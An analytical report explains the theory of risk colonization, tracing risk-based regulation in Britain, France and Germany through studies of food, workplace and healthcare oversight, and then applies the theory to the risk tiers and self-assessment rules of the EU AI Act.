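# Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell's theory of risk colonization and the risk-based regulation of AI

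## Secondary risk and the rise of risk-based regulation in Britain

Risk colonization is the process by which risk comes to define what regulators govern, how they govern it and why. In *A theory of risk colonization*, Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) argued that risk spread through regulation largely because regulators needed to account for their own possible failures, and less because society had become more dangerous. They distinguished threats to the public from threats to the regulator, and held that managing either one feeds back on the other.

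The theory came out of Britain, where regulators had begun to describe their work as risk management by the early 2000s. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, was arguing at the time that professionals and officials spent more and more of their effort protecting themselves.

### Regulating by probability and impact

Risk-based regulation means setting rules or directing regulators' effort according to the probability and severity of harm, and accepting that some harm will remain. For example, an inspectorate might visit a chemical plant every month and a bakery every ten years, having estimated what could go wrong at each and how badly. An inspectorate that visits every workplace once a year is not using a risk-based approach. The residual risk is the danger that remains after safeguards are in place and that someone has judged acceptable.

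The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, was one of the first British agencies to adopt risk-based regulation. Hutter (2005), in *The Attractions of Risk-based Regulation*, points to the executive's 1988 document on nuclear power stations. The document defined a tolerable risk as one that people will live with in return for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly. Employers had to spend more on reducing higher risks, and for the lowest risks it might be reasonable to spend nothing.

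The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which combined the supervision of Britain's financial firms in one body, committed to a risk-based approach from the start. Under the scheme it described in 2000, supervisors scored each risk on probability factors (how likely the event was) and impact factors (how large and significant the problem would be). The combined score measured the risk to the FSA's objectives. The FSA used this score, along with the costs and benefits of the available tools, to rank problems, choose a response and decide where to assign staff. A firm with good internal controls counted as a lower risk and could expect lighter inspection.

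The scale therefore measured risk to the regulator's objectives. Consumer protection was one of them, so a large loss to the public would normally count, but risk to the objectives is not the same as risk to the public. Hutter adds that the probability scores looked more objective than they were, because they rested on judgement and nobody had a measure that would give different assessors the same number.

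The FSA also said openly that it would not prevent every failure. A regulator that concentrates on the largest risks will leave alone some firms that a visit might have saved. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to chartered accountants, Power (2004) observed that some regulators had begun telling the public that regulation is not insurance. He saw this candour as reputation management, an attempt to persuade people not to expect zero failures, and he doubted that it would work. The demise of Equitable Life, a British life insurer, might look tolerable in the statistics, but it was a catastrophe for the many people who lost money, and no earlier statement from a regulator would determine how they reacted.

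### Why the approach spread

Complaints of over-regulation helped risk-based regulation take hold in Britain. From the mid-1980s, governments campaigned against the cost of rules to business. They relaunched their deregulation drive in 1992 and passed a Deregulation and Contracting Out Act in 1994. Hutter connects this campaign with the "new public management", a set of reforms that brought private-sector methods into government. Regulators had to show that they used their own money well and had counted the costs they imposed on others. A risk-scoring scheme helped with both by giving them a visible reason to inspect one firm and not another. It also came from business, which reformers treated almost without question as the model of good management.

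Privatization made secondary risk matter more, because it left much of the oversight of the economy to specialist agencies that had to justify themselves to ministers, companies and the public. Hutter argues that much of the appeal of risk-based regulation was that it helped agencies manage their own political and legal risks by letting them demonstrate that they had taken reasonable steps. She worked at the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation, as did Power and members of Rothstein's team, so the agreement among them is not independent confirmation. Hutter also gives a reason that has little to do with blame. The FSA had inherited one assessment scheme from the Bank of England's supervisors and another from the securities regulator, and a common risk template gave staff with different histories a shared language.

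The spread was uneven, more "drift than domination" in Hutter's phrase. The Environment Agency had used risk assessments across its work, yet a survey of its website in 2000 and 2001 found hardly any mention of risk. By 2005 the site had a section on risk and the agency had a risk team. Much of this evidence comes from websites and official documents, and Hutter warns that these show how agencies wished to appear.

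According to Power, crises and failures were a main reason why the British state came to think of itself as a risk manager. They included BSE, or mad cow disease, the handling of foot and mouth disease, and failed projects such as one at the passport office. BSE did particular damage to trust because ministers had assured the public that beef was safe before they acknowledged in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. Departments put new effort into explaining risks and consulting the public about them, partly because scientists could no longer decide alone what was acceptable, and partly, in Power's view, to protect the government's own reputation.

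In May 2005, Prime Minister Tony Blair argued in his *Speech on Risk and the State* (Blair, 2005) that public bodies were trying to eliminate risk at a cost out of all proportion to the danger. He said that critics will castigate a regulator who fails to act on a risk that then materializes, but nobody rewards one who rightly declines to regulate. Blair called this a "one-sided bet" and concluded that regulators will always err on the side of caution. This conclusion is too strong. *Business Risk Management in Government*, a paper on how departments were adopting company methods, notes that critics berated public servants almost as often for being too risk-averse. Blair's speech is an example of that criticism.

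Blair argued that fear of blame changes behaviour regardless of how common accidents and claims are. By his own figures, accident claims had fallen by 5.3% between 2000 and 2005, and one pupil had died in the seven to ten million school visits of 2003. Yet one council had taken down hanging baskets that had hung for 18 years without hurting anyone. He said the government would therefore legislate to make regulators use "a rigorous risk-based approach", and the public would sometimes have to accept that no one was to blame.

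In the speech in which he recommended risk-based regulation, Blair also criticised the FSA, one of its most committed practitioners, for going too far. He complained that respectable firms saw the FSA as a serious brake on business. Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2011), in *From the ‘Neurotic’ to the ‘Rationalising’ State*, describe risk-based regulation as a major part of policy in Labour's third term. Bridget Hutter and Nigel Dodd, writing in the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation's *Risk&Regulation, Financial Crisis Special* (2008), argued that the speech was part of a political climate hostile to regulation, which the FSA's chair, Adair Turner, later called an obstacle to doing the job.

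### Power's argument

Power had given his lecture eleven months before Blair spoke, and he began with a narrower subject, the work of auditors. In the 1980s an auditor's model of risk covered the client's business, whose accounts might contain a serious error, and the audit itself, whose sampling might miss it. Over time the accounting firms added the danger to themselves. Power calls the danger that the accounts are wrong a primary risk, meaning one that an organization or profession exists to handle. A secondary risk is the danger to whoever handles it, such as blame, liability or lost reputation.

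Accounting firms responded to lawsuits by screening clients more carefully and tightening their internal reviews, which was reasonable for each firm. But accountants hold a monopoly on auditing because the economy depends on reliable accounts, and Power worried about a profession that kept the monopoly while focusing mainly on its own risks. He saw the same shift in insurance, other professions and government. His evidence at this point was slight. He had leafed through twenty years of accountancy magazines, and he called the result impressionistic.

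Internal controls, the procedures by which an organization checks its own conduct, were once a private matter for managers. In Britain, the Turnbull report of 1999 made them the basis of good corporate governance, and schools, universities and hospitals copied the model. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, required directors to evaluate their controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on them. Controls had become public evidence of good conduct, and Power argued that this leads people to work on improving the evidence. As procedures become more detailed, staff worry more about visible lapses in compliance and have less attention for the dangers the procedures are meant to control.

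Concern for reputation removed the last limit on what organizations had to manage. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, at sea. Calculations had shown that this would do the least environmental harm, but Shell had not made the case to the public. Campaigners organized against the company, drivers boycotted its petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and it lost money. Accountants had an example from their own profession in Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed because of what a few employees had done. Auditors normally disregard sums too small to affect a reader's view of the accounts. That rule fails for reputation, because a minor fine can do great damage once newspapers and courts take it up. If any event might threaten an organization's reputation, the organization has to manage all of them, which is where the lecture gets its title.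 In *Risky business*, a short article for accountants, Power called this an endless quest for "knowing the unknowable".

Power said that people in developed economies are much safer from natural hazards than they used to be, although progress has created hazards of its own. He thought that expectations had risen and people had become more willing to hold organizations to them, not that the world had simply become more dangerous. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell made a related claim about regulators two years later.

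Power's case against defensive behaviour rests on two examples. New British rules required accountants and lawyers to report suspected money laundering to the National Criminal Intelligence Service, and the press expected a wave of reports from professionals who only wanted to protect themselves, though Power had no count of such reports. University teachers had also been writing increasingly bland references for their students, so employers learned to discount the references and hired consultants to investigate candidates instead.

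The professionals in these stories are acting sensibly. A teacher who writes a frank reference faces the consequences if the student complains, while the benefit goes to an employer the teacher may never meet. Power insisted that individual teachers, doctors and accountants were not at fault, and that each rule they worked under was reasonable by itself. The harm is cumulative, as professionals keep their real opinions to themselves or wrap them in disclaimers, and the patient or client who needs someone's judgement gets standard wording instead. No firm can safely drop its defences on its own, because it would be exposed while others stayed protected. Power expected little from changing liability law, since these habits had by then become part of how organizations run.

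Power raised an objection to his own distinction between primary and secondary risk. For a company whose main asset is its name, the secondary risk may be the primary risk, and spending money to protect the name is then sensible. Power accepted this for companies with valuable brands, but answered that the problem remains for the individuals inside them, to whom blame can do serious harm. This answer is sound, because a manager can avoid blame in ways that do not help the company. But it moves the problem from the organization to its staff, and does not explain how to tell when protecting its reputation stops serving the purpose of an organization that depends on public trust.

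Power argued that managers should be able to question the effects of their own control systems, build workplaces where people can admit mistakes, and use scenarios to imagine what might go wrong. He thought politicians and the public needed a "politics of uncertainty", in which people can say beforehand that failure is possible and accept afterwards that it is not always blameworthy. Rogues would still be held responsible for their actions. *Is risk management dangerous?*, an article for risk managers, includes a passage from the book version of his argument in which he calls for a proportionate response to decisions that prove "wrong though honestly and reasonably made".

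Power admitted that this might sound idealistic. Early in the lecture he presents the regulators' statement that things can go wrong as reputation management, but near the end he presents it as a first step towards the new politics. It can be both, and an observer cannot tell from the words alone whether a regulator is being honest about its limits or preparing its excuses.

### What Power revised after the financial crisis

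The 2008 financial crisis led Power to shift his attention from defensive people to the design of the systems they used. He criticized enterprise risk management, an approach that had spread since the mid-1990s and aimed to bring all of an organization's risks into one framework of controls. In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) judged that the security it offers is limited at best and illusory at worst.

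Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a review of the article, quotes Power's reasons at length. The framework assumes that an organization has a single "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to bear, but its sales staff and its auditors will want different amounts. Power proposed treating appetite as something that people with different values have to negotiate. The framework also generates audit trails that comfort the people who produce them, and Power described these trails as "a defence against anxiety". Finally, each firm builds controls into its own operations, and these controls cannot account for its connections with other firms.

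That last point goes beyond the 2004 lecture, in which Power argued that people preoccupied with blame stopped exercising judgement and should be trusted more. He now argued that the system could have failed even if every bank had had its controls in order, because much of the danger lay in what banks owed one another. He saw a better model in business continuity management, in which specialists from different fields plan together how to keep an organization running through a disaster. In a forerunner of the article, his essay in the same 2008 special issue, Power had also called for more stress testing, in which staff follow a bad scenario through to its consequences. There he repeated a suggestion that firms spent twenty hours on rule-based compliance for every hour on such work, but said that it needed checking.

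In the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation's *Risk&Regulation* (2011), Power conceded that he had not predicted the crash in his earlier book *Organized Uncertainty*, but argued that he had identified part of the mechanism. He argued that organizations had followed the same risk management principles above all to avoid blame, so their systems and thinking converged, and that this loss of variety was itself an enormous risk. On this account, secondary risk management had helped to create a primary risk. The claim is plausible, but Power made it after the crash and did not compare banks that had followed the standards closely with banks that had not. He added that people discussing risk appetite had lost sight of whose appetite counted, since the public ultimately bore the losses and had not been consulted.

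The crisis also tested the FSA's bargain with the public. The FSA had warned that some firms would fail, but this won it little patience, and by the autumn of 2008 critics were calling it the "Falling aSleep Authority". In 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, had called the risk-based approach the correct modern model of regulation. Three years later the political scientist Martin Lodge, writing in the special issue, judged that it had failed both as a technique and as an idea. Its tools had not detected the risks building up across the financial system. Its premise that society could tolerate a few casualties failed when fear of individual losses turned into general panic and governments found that they could not let people suffer those losses. In the same issue, the legal scholar Julia Black gave a reason not to blame regulatory style alone. The US Securities and Exchange Commission relied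 on detailed rules where the FSA favoured broad principles, and it had been equally unable to prevent the crisis.

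## How risk colonization works and where it has been found

Rothstein and colleagues define a societal risk as a threat to members of society or their environment, such as the danger that contaminated meat will make people ill. An institutional risk is a threat to a regulatory organization, or to the legitimacy of its rules and methods. If a food regulator's staff have not visited a slaughterhouse for three years and a newspaper might find out, the regulator runs an institutional risk even if the meat is safe. Institutional risk resembles Power's secondary risk, but it also covers doubts about the rules, such as a loss of public faith in how an agency sets safety limits.

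Rothstein summarized the theory for general readers in *Risk & Regulation* (2006), the magazine of the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation (CARR). The sociologists Ulrich Beck and Frank Furedi had already tried to explain the interest in risk. Beck thought modern societies face new kinds of danger, while Furedi blamed scaremongers for a climate of fear. Rothstein instead explained the interest by regulators' own failures, although the 2006 paper also allows for the discovery of new risks, the growth of regulation and the appeal of risk as a way of organizing decisions.

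### The first stage: failures become risks

Rothstein treats regulation as a control system, an idea from his earlier work with the political scientist Christopher Hood. Officials set a goal, check what is happening and step in when results fall short. They will always miss something, because inspectors are few, knowledge is uncertain, companies break rules and several bodies share the responsibility. If nobody examines the system closely, these failures can stay hidden until it is too late. Rothstein gives the example of British abattoirs, where officials failed to enforce BSE controls in the early 1990s.

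Demands for coherence, transparency and accountability expose such gaps. Officials have to record their failures and anticipate future ones, and they start to count kinds of failure that nobody had counted before. An agency's record can therefore look worse even though its work hasn't changed.

Independent agencies felt this pressure most. A traditional government department could make decisions through opaque procedures and have an elected minister defend them. When something went wrong, it was often unclear which of the bodies involved was to blame. Agencies had no elected heads, so governments scrutinized them more closely, and risk helped the agencies justify their decisions.

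Rothstein took from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea that the concept of risk makes failure legitimate by anticipating it. For example, if an agency promises to keep a town from flooding, any flood is a failure, but if it promises only to keep the chance of a flood below one in a hundred each year, a flood can happen without breaking the promise. In *Exploring national cultures of risk governance*, Rothstein describes how Britain's environment department stopped talking about "flood defence", started talking about "flood risk management", and set explicit limits to what it was responsible for.

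As the state held its agencies to account for failures, they also came to treat offenders on probation, mental health patients and child welfare as problems of risk management, though people had not usually thought of these as risks. When violent criminals reoffended after leaving prison, probation officers defended their work as "managing risk" and no longer as "securing public safety". Under the new description, the crime can be an outcome that the service had foreseen and accepted. That may be honest, since no probation service can prevent every crime, but it is also convenient for the service.

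### The second stage: protecting the regulator changes protection of the public

Calling a danger a risk does not always protect the regulator. If an agency rates a danger as small and people die from it, the rating may become part of the scandal. The public may also object more to one accident that kills a hundred people than to a hundred accidents that kill one person each, although a risk assessor would count them as equal. Regulators may then begin to manage institutional risk as a separate task. They can try to persuade people that their decisions are legitimate, pass the blame to someone else, or build public reactions into their methods.

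The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) built public reactions into its methods through its concept of "societal concerns". It was trying to quantify and respond to public anxiety about activities that it considered well managed but that could damage its reputation, such as children's activity centres. If inspectors give these centres extra attention because parents are anxious, the institutional risk to HSE's reputation has changed how it handles the societal risk to children.

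The change creates new institutional risks. Once an agency scores public concern, critics can ask why it gave an activity a low score, and the agency has one more decision to defend. Rothstein and his co-authors call this a spiralling feedback loop, and Rothstein has suggested it may bring ever more areas of policy under risk management.

Organizations can also misjudge the threat to themselves. Rothstein's examples are the removal of hanging baskets, which Blair had also criticized, and a rise in caesarean sections while legal claims against the National Health Service (NHS) fell. The rise in caesareans is weak evidence, because doctors and patients choose them for many reasons. Rothstein suggested that the prospect of a front-page exposé might affect officials as dread affects the public, making them overestimate some dangers and neglect others that nobody is writing about.

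Rothstein thought that regulators' protection of themselves could crowd out protection of the public, but he treated this as one possible result, although people often summarize it as the theory's claim. In the CARR article he wrote that managing institutional risk can also improve protection, for example by encouraging regulators to make more robust decisions. An agency that fears a public inquiry may check its assumptions more carefully. He worried that people who confuse institutional risk with risk to the public would not notice when a regulator trades one against the other.

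Rothstein also warned that his model is idealized. It describes a tight system in which officials must record, anticipate and account for every gap. Real oversight is looser and patchier, so he expected risk ideas to spread more in some fields than in others. This caveat is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because where risk ideas fail to spread, a defender can always say that oversight was too loose. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to establish how tight oversight is in a field before they look at whether risk ideas have spread there.

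### An example with ten inspectors

An invented example shows when a regulator's interests conflict with the public's. A workplace regulator has ten inspectors and must cover two hazards. In a year, one inspector can prevent four injuries from hazard A or one from hazard B. An injury from A is routine and brings the regulator one unit of blame, while an injury from B makes the news and brings ten.

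| Where all ten inspectors go | Injuries prevented | Blame avoided at first | Blame avoided if each injury at A costs 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Hazard B | 10 | 100 | 100 |

A regulator minimizes injuries by sending all its inspectors to hazard A. Sending them all to hazard B minimizes blame, but 30 more people get hurt each year. If journalists start to report on hazard A, the blame for each injury there might rise to three units. An inspector would then prevent 12 units of blame at A and 10 at B, so a regulator that only wanted to protect itself would also send all its inspectors to A. Both aims lead to this choice once each injury at A brings more than 2.5 units of blame.

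More scrutiny does not help if it increases blame for both hazards in the same proportion. If blame tripled everywhere, an inspector would prevent 12 units of blame at A and 30 at B, so the regulator would keep the inspector at B. An inspector prevents four times as many injuries at A, so preventing injuries conflicts with avoiding blame whenever an injury at B brings more than four times as much blame as one at A.

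The agreement may not last, either. With all the inspectors at A, a run of injuries at B might cause enough outrage to raise the blame for each one from 10 units to 13, and the regulator would send them back to B. The example also assumes that all injuries are equally serious. If those at B were usually fatal, the extra blame might reflect the extra harm, and B could be the right place for the inspectors.

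### Britain, France and Germany

Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2013), in *Risk and the limits of governance*, compared the UK, France and Germany to find out why risk-based approaches had spread unevenly. These approaches had "colonised" British governance, but their use was much more limited in France and Germany, although all three governments were under similar pressure to save money. Rothstein and colleagues attributed the difference to each country's norms of governance and to how its institutions identify bad outcomes and decide whether to accept them.

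French citizens expect the state to provide security, which conflicts with tolerating a managed risk. The constitution also guarantees equality, whereas a risk-based approach may require some people to suffer for the collective good. During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, vaccinating a third of the population would have been enough for herd immunity, but the health minister decided to vaccinate everyone because she had no legal grounds for choosing which third should go first.

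In Germany the obstacle is the *Schutzpflicht*, the state's duty to protect people from dangers. Nineteenth-century liberals regarded such protection as one of the few legitimate reasons for the state to interfere in people's lives. In recent decades the duty has become the constitutional basis for laws on subjects from nuclear safety to rented housing. The state must act if there is a danger and may not act if there is none. Courts tolerate very small residual risks but have no way to weigh risks between these extremes against costs and benefits. When opponents of nuclear power challenged the safety of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, the courts could not agree on an acceptable level of risk and issued inconsistent judgments.

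German officials sometimes set acceptable probabilities. Krieger's *The limits and variety of risk-based governance* (2013) compares flood management in Germany and England, and Rothstein draws on his work to show the limits of the German approach. The German state promises protection against any flood that occurs at least once in a hundred years. Because its duty is to all citizens, it gives a sparsely populated valley the same protection as a city. The policy is therefore based on how likely a flood is but not on how much damage it would do. Paul and Huber's *A Generalisable Promise of Risk* (2014) examines risk-based self-regulation in German workplace safety, which also differs from the British account of a central government spreading risk management from the top.

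French and German officials also have reputations to protect, but they protected them in other ways. French ministries set up early warning systems, contingency plans and crisis units to catch the first sign of failure by the state. German authorities left difficult trade-offs to experts and organized interests, whose negotiations are less open than court proceedings. Institutional risk therefore produces risk colonization only where laws and customs also allow officials to say openly that some harm is acceptable. But France, Germany and the UK differ in so many ways that comparing just these three countries cannot show which difference mattered most.

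### Why British regulators adopted risk

Comparing two fields within one country removes some of this difficulty, because the political system and legal culture are the same. In *Mobilizing risk*, Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues (2015) compared food safety and workplace safety in the UK. They analysed policy documents and interviewed about twenty regulators, and one of them had worked in environmental health for more than 25 years.

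Workplace safety and food safety regulation have different goals. Since 1974, British employers have had to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lets them weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it. Food businesses cannot do this, because the law has forbidden them since 1872 to sell food that is injurious to health. The BSE crisis did not change this rule, although it led the government to create the Food Standards Agency. Inspection is risk-based in both fields except for meat, where an inspector still checks every carcass against a list of diseases, many of them now rare.

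Demeritt and colleagues found that political pressure and European law did little to bring about risk-based inspection in these fields. Local authorities had adopted it voluntarily from the late 1980s, long before central government made it compulsory for all regulators. They wanted to act proportionately, make the best use of scarce staff and deflect blame. One senior inspector said the approach helped justify inspectors' choices to companies that wanted a lighter touch and to unions that worried about safety.

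The evidence on blame comes largely from how the two fields are organized. The HSE both sets rules and enforces them, so it has few others to blame when something goes wrong. The Food Standards Agency leaves most enforcement to local authorities and can pass the blame to them or to businesses. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell predict that regulators will want risk-based methods more when they both set and enforce the rules. Two cases cannot confirm this prediction, but researchers can test it in other fields.

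The HSE's response to one disaster shows how a regulator can protect itself and the public at the same time. In 2004, 23 Chinese cockle-pickers drowned in Morecambe Bay. An HSE spokesman deflected blame by saying that nobody could be sure it would not happen again and that "life is full of risk", but the HSE also revised its guidance and strengthened enforcement.

The theory explains the inspections in this study better than it explains the goals. The "reasonably practicable" rule for all workplaces came from a 1972 review by Lord Robens, the chair of the National Coal Board. Robens took the principle from mining law and wanted to extend protection to millions of workers the existing rules did not cover. His review came before the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s that brought regulators under closer scrutiny, so regulators' fear of blame cannot have been the main cause of the rule.

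### Later results from the HowSAFE project

The study of food and workplace safety was part of HowSAFE (How States Account for Failure in Europe), a project by four universities in the UK, France, Germany and the Netherlands. According to *How states account for failure in Europe, Interview data* (Rothstein, 2017), the project ran from 2013 to 2016 and covered workplace safety, flooding, food safety, healthcare, criminal justice and education. The British team conducted 56 interviews. Most were with senior regulators whom readers could have identified from what they said, so the public archive holds only three redacted transcripts. Other researchers cannot check the team's conclusions against most of the interviews.

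From 2004, EU law required member states to inspect food businesses on the basis of risk, considering both the hazards of the business and its record of compliance. In *Why regulators assess risk differently*, Borraz, Beaussier and colleagues (2022) used 50 interviews, official audits and a survey of the German states to study how countries applied this rule. They found that England, France, Germany and the Netherlands had each designed a different scoring method.

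The French method gives most weight to the hazard. A high-volume business that makes hazardous food for vulnerable customers scores 320 points even with a perfect record, while a low-volume business that makes equally hazardous food for ordinary customers scores only 160 with the worst possible record. In England and Germany, the second business would count as riskier. The Dutch method at first scored businesses only on their records, but staff cuts left inspectors without recent information on many of them. The Dutch agency later stopped using the scores to set priorities and let inspectors choose which businesses to visit within the problem areas it had identified.

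Inspectors in all four countries admitted that the rule had mostly formalized what they were already doing. This matters for the theory because, as Rothstein had warned in 2006, regulators can adopt the vocabulary of risk without letting it govern their work. Fear of blame mattered in France, where inspectors remembered being criticized after earlier food scandals and did not want to trust companies' own safety certificates. But Borraz and colleagues also attribute the French method to the principle of equal treatment and to distrust of private certificates, and they explain the differences among the four countries mainly by legal tradition and the organization of business.

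*Varieties of Risk Regulation in Europe*, another study by the project, compared workplace safety in the same four countries. British law openly balances risk against cost, while the other countries' laws promise more ambitious levels of safety. The study found no systematic difference in how strict the protections were, because all four countries made trade-offs and differed mainly in how openly they did so. On this evidence, British officials' willingness to call some harm acceptable did not leave workers with weaker rules than elsewhere, which counts against the crowding-out summary for workplace safety.

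Risk-based regulation has been less successful in healthcare. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016), a study of how care quality is regulated in the English NHS, is based on policy documents and interviews with 15 senior figures. The Care Quality Commission, which took over this work in 2009, had to oversee almost 50,000 health and social care providers. It replaced regular inspections with a statistical system that used about 1,400 indicators to identify the providers most likely to break its standards. After the system failed to detect several serious cases of bad care, the commission introduced a simpler one with 150 indicators. A separate evaluation found that the simpler system was wrong more often than right.

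Risk-based methods did not protect the commission from blame. Two of its chairs and a chief executive resigned between 2008 and 2012. After a scandal over poor care at the Mid-Staffordshire hospital trust, the commission lowered the level of statistical risk that would trigger an inspection. A former minister told the researchers that the commission had been afraid of being "held out to dry". A lower threshold may help inspectors find more bad care, but it also produces more false alarms and takes up more of their time.

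The scores created an institutional risk, much as the theory's second stage predicts. When the commission published risk ratings for family doctors' surgeries, the doctors complained that the ratings were inaccurate and damaged public confidence. The commission had to publish raw statistics instead and stop implying that variation between surgeries meant that patients were in danger.

Beaussier and colleagues conclude that risk-based regulation needs clear goals, reliable risk assessments, penalties that regulators can use, and politicians who will tolerate the outcomes they agreed to accept. The NHS lacked several of these. Regulators nevertheless kept the approach, partly because the law required it and partly because it still promised a way to account for the limits of their work. The King's Fund (2025), a health policy charity, reported in December that the commission was rebuilding its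 approach again. The charity's advice covered risk-based regulation, among other subjects.

### Three signs of risk colonization

The following test is original to this report and adapts Rothstein's theory for use in other fields. A field that shows all three signs is probably undergoing risk colonization, which may leave the public better or worse protected.

1. **Officials redefine failure as tolerated risk.** An event that once counted as a failure becomes an outcome that someone accepted in advance, as happened with reoffending on probation. To show this, a researcher needs earlier documents that treat the same event differently. An agency that has always said it cannot prevent everything is simply practising risk-based regulation.

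2. **Effort follows blame more than expected harm.** Staff and money go where a failure would embarrass the regulator, even though they would prevent more harm elsewhere. This is the hardest sign to establish, because it requires estimates of both blame and harm, like the numbers in the inspector example. Heavy spending on a rare disaster is not enough, since the disaster may be bad enough to justify it.

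3. **Officials recast new matters as risks.** Subjects that people used to discuss in other terms, such as child welfare or the quality of hospital care, become matters of probability and impact. A newly discovered danger such as BSE does not count, because it threatened people's health before any regulator described it as a risk.

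## Risk tiers and regulators' exposure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, proposed by the European Commission in 2021 and passed in 2024, sorts uses of AI into tiers by how much harm they might do and sets stricter duties for the riskier ones. European lawyers had long treated many of these harms, such as discrimination in hiring, as violations of rights, so the Act is a good place to look for risk colonization outside Britain.

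### The tiers

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a product with a use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained component inside it, and one general-purpose model can serve many systems. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

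| Class | Example | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; tools that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent | Nobody may sell or use it | 2 February 2025 (sexual images: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk: listed uses | Software that filters job applications | Manage risks, check data, keep records, allow human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
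| High-risk: regulated products | A safety component in a medical device | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | A chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No specific duties | – |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable language models | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | 2 August 2025 (enforcement: 2 August 2026) |

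The listed uses are in an appendix, Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

A general-purpose model normally enters the systemic-risk class if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) objects that risk also depends on how well developers train a model and what people use it for, and that models below the threshold can be just as dangerous. He adds that France and Germany lobbied for a threshold that would spare their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. If so, industrial policy shaped the threshold more than any regulator's fear of blame did.

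### Who decides what is acceptable

Legislators wrote the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. The Commission can amend the high-risk list, but the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block an amendment within three months.

The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, makes the next decisions. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify and estimate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them enough that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, but the duty falls on the provider, so the provider makes it. For most listed uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance, and outside assessors are required mainly for biometric systems. National market surveillance authorities can check the provider's work afterwards.

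In Britain, by contrast, the Health and Safety Executive itself told the public which risks from nuclear power were tolerable. An AI authority that is criticized can point to a company's file, much as the Food Standards Agency can point to local authorities, but it will still have to explain why it did not examine the file sooner.

Ebers notes that providers' decisions are limited because Article 9 applies only to systems the law already classes as high-risk. Their task is therefore mostly to reduce risks, and much less to assess whether those risks are serious.

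### Software that reformats job applications

Article 6(3) makes an exception to this top-down sorting. For example, a company might sell software that converts CVs in any layout into a standard form for a recruiter to read. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, but the company could claim that its product is not high-risk because it only rearranges text.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

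- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It looks for patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result.
- It prepares material for an assessment.

The company's claim that its system performs a narrow procedural task looks strong, because the Act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. The claim would fail if the company added a feature that scored each applicant's reliability, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

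The claim might also be wrong for the plain version. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, of which 800 list foreign qualifications, and the software drops those qualifications from 200 of them. The company can truthfully report that 98% of applications came through intact, although one in four applicants with foreign qualifications now looks less qualified than they are. Ebers argues more generally that risk analysis tends to look at the average citizen and can dismiss severe harm to individuals. The software has influenced who gets an interview, though the company might reply that its task is still narrow.

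The company has to write down its assessment before it sells the software, and enter the product in a public EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but kept both duties. Its preamble calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the amendment removed two items from the database entry, including the short summary of why the company thinks its system is not high-risk. The public can still see which of the four conditions the company relies on, but only an authority can ask for its reasons.

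If the claim is wrong, the law puts most of the blame on the provider. Under Article 80 of the 2024 Act, an authority that has reason to doubt a claim evaluates the system and can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. The provider faces a fine if it does not comply in time, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. An honest mistake therefore first brings an order to correct it. The employer is still responsible under discrimination law for whom it rejects. The authority faces no penalty, but it faces an institutional risk because the product was already in the database and a journalist can ask why nobody requested the assessment.

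None of this binds the company before 2 December 2027. If it lawfully starts selling the software before then and never significantly changes the design, it will never have to make the claim, unless the software is intended for public authorities, in which case the deadline for compliance is August 2030.

### The three signs in the Act

Ebers does not discuss risk colonization, so using its three signs to read the Act is an original inference here.

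Article 9 lets a company judge some remaining danger to people's rights acceptable, but officials have not redefined the resulting harm as a tolerated risk. An employer who discriminates still breaks EU equality law, however carefully the software's provider assessed the residual risk. Authorities can also act against a system that meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers people. Officials might begin to tolerate such harm in practice if they came to treat complete documentation as a sufficient answer to a complaint.

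It is not yet possible to tell whether effort follows blame more than expected harm, because nobody has the estimates of harm. Ebers reports that the Commission relied heavily on public consultations with closed questions and conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the Council then added further uses to the lists with little or no explanation. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. This is a serious criticism of the Act, but it does not show that fear of blame produced the compromise.

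The Act much more clearly recasts other matters as risks. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and applies this definition to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Whether a school may reject a pupil, or a state may reject an asylum seeker, used to be a legal question. When software helps make the decision, the Act now also treats it as a matter of risk management.

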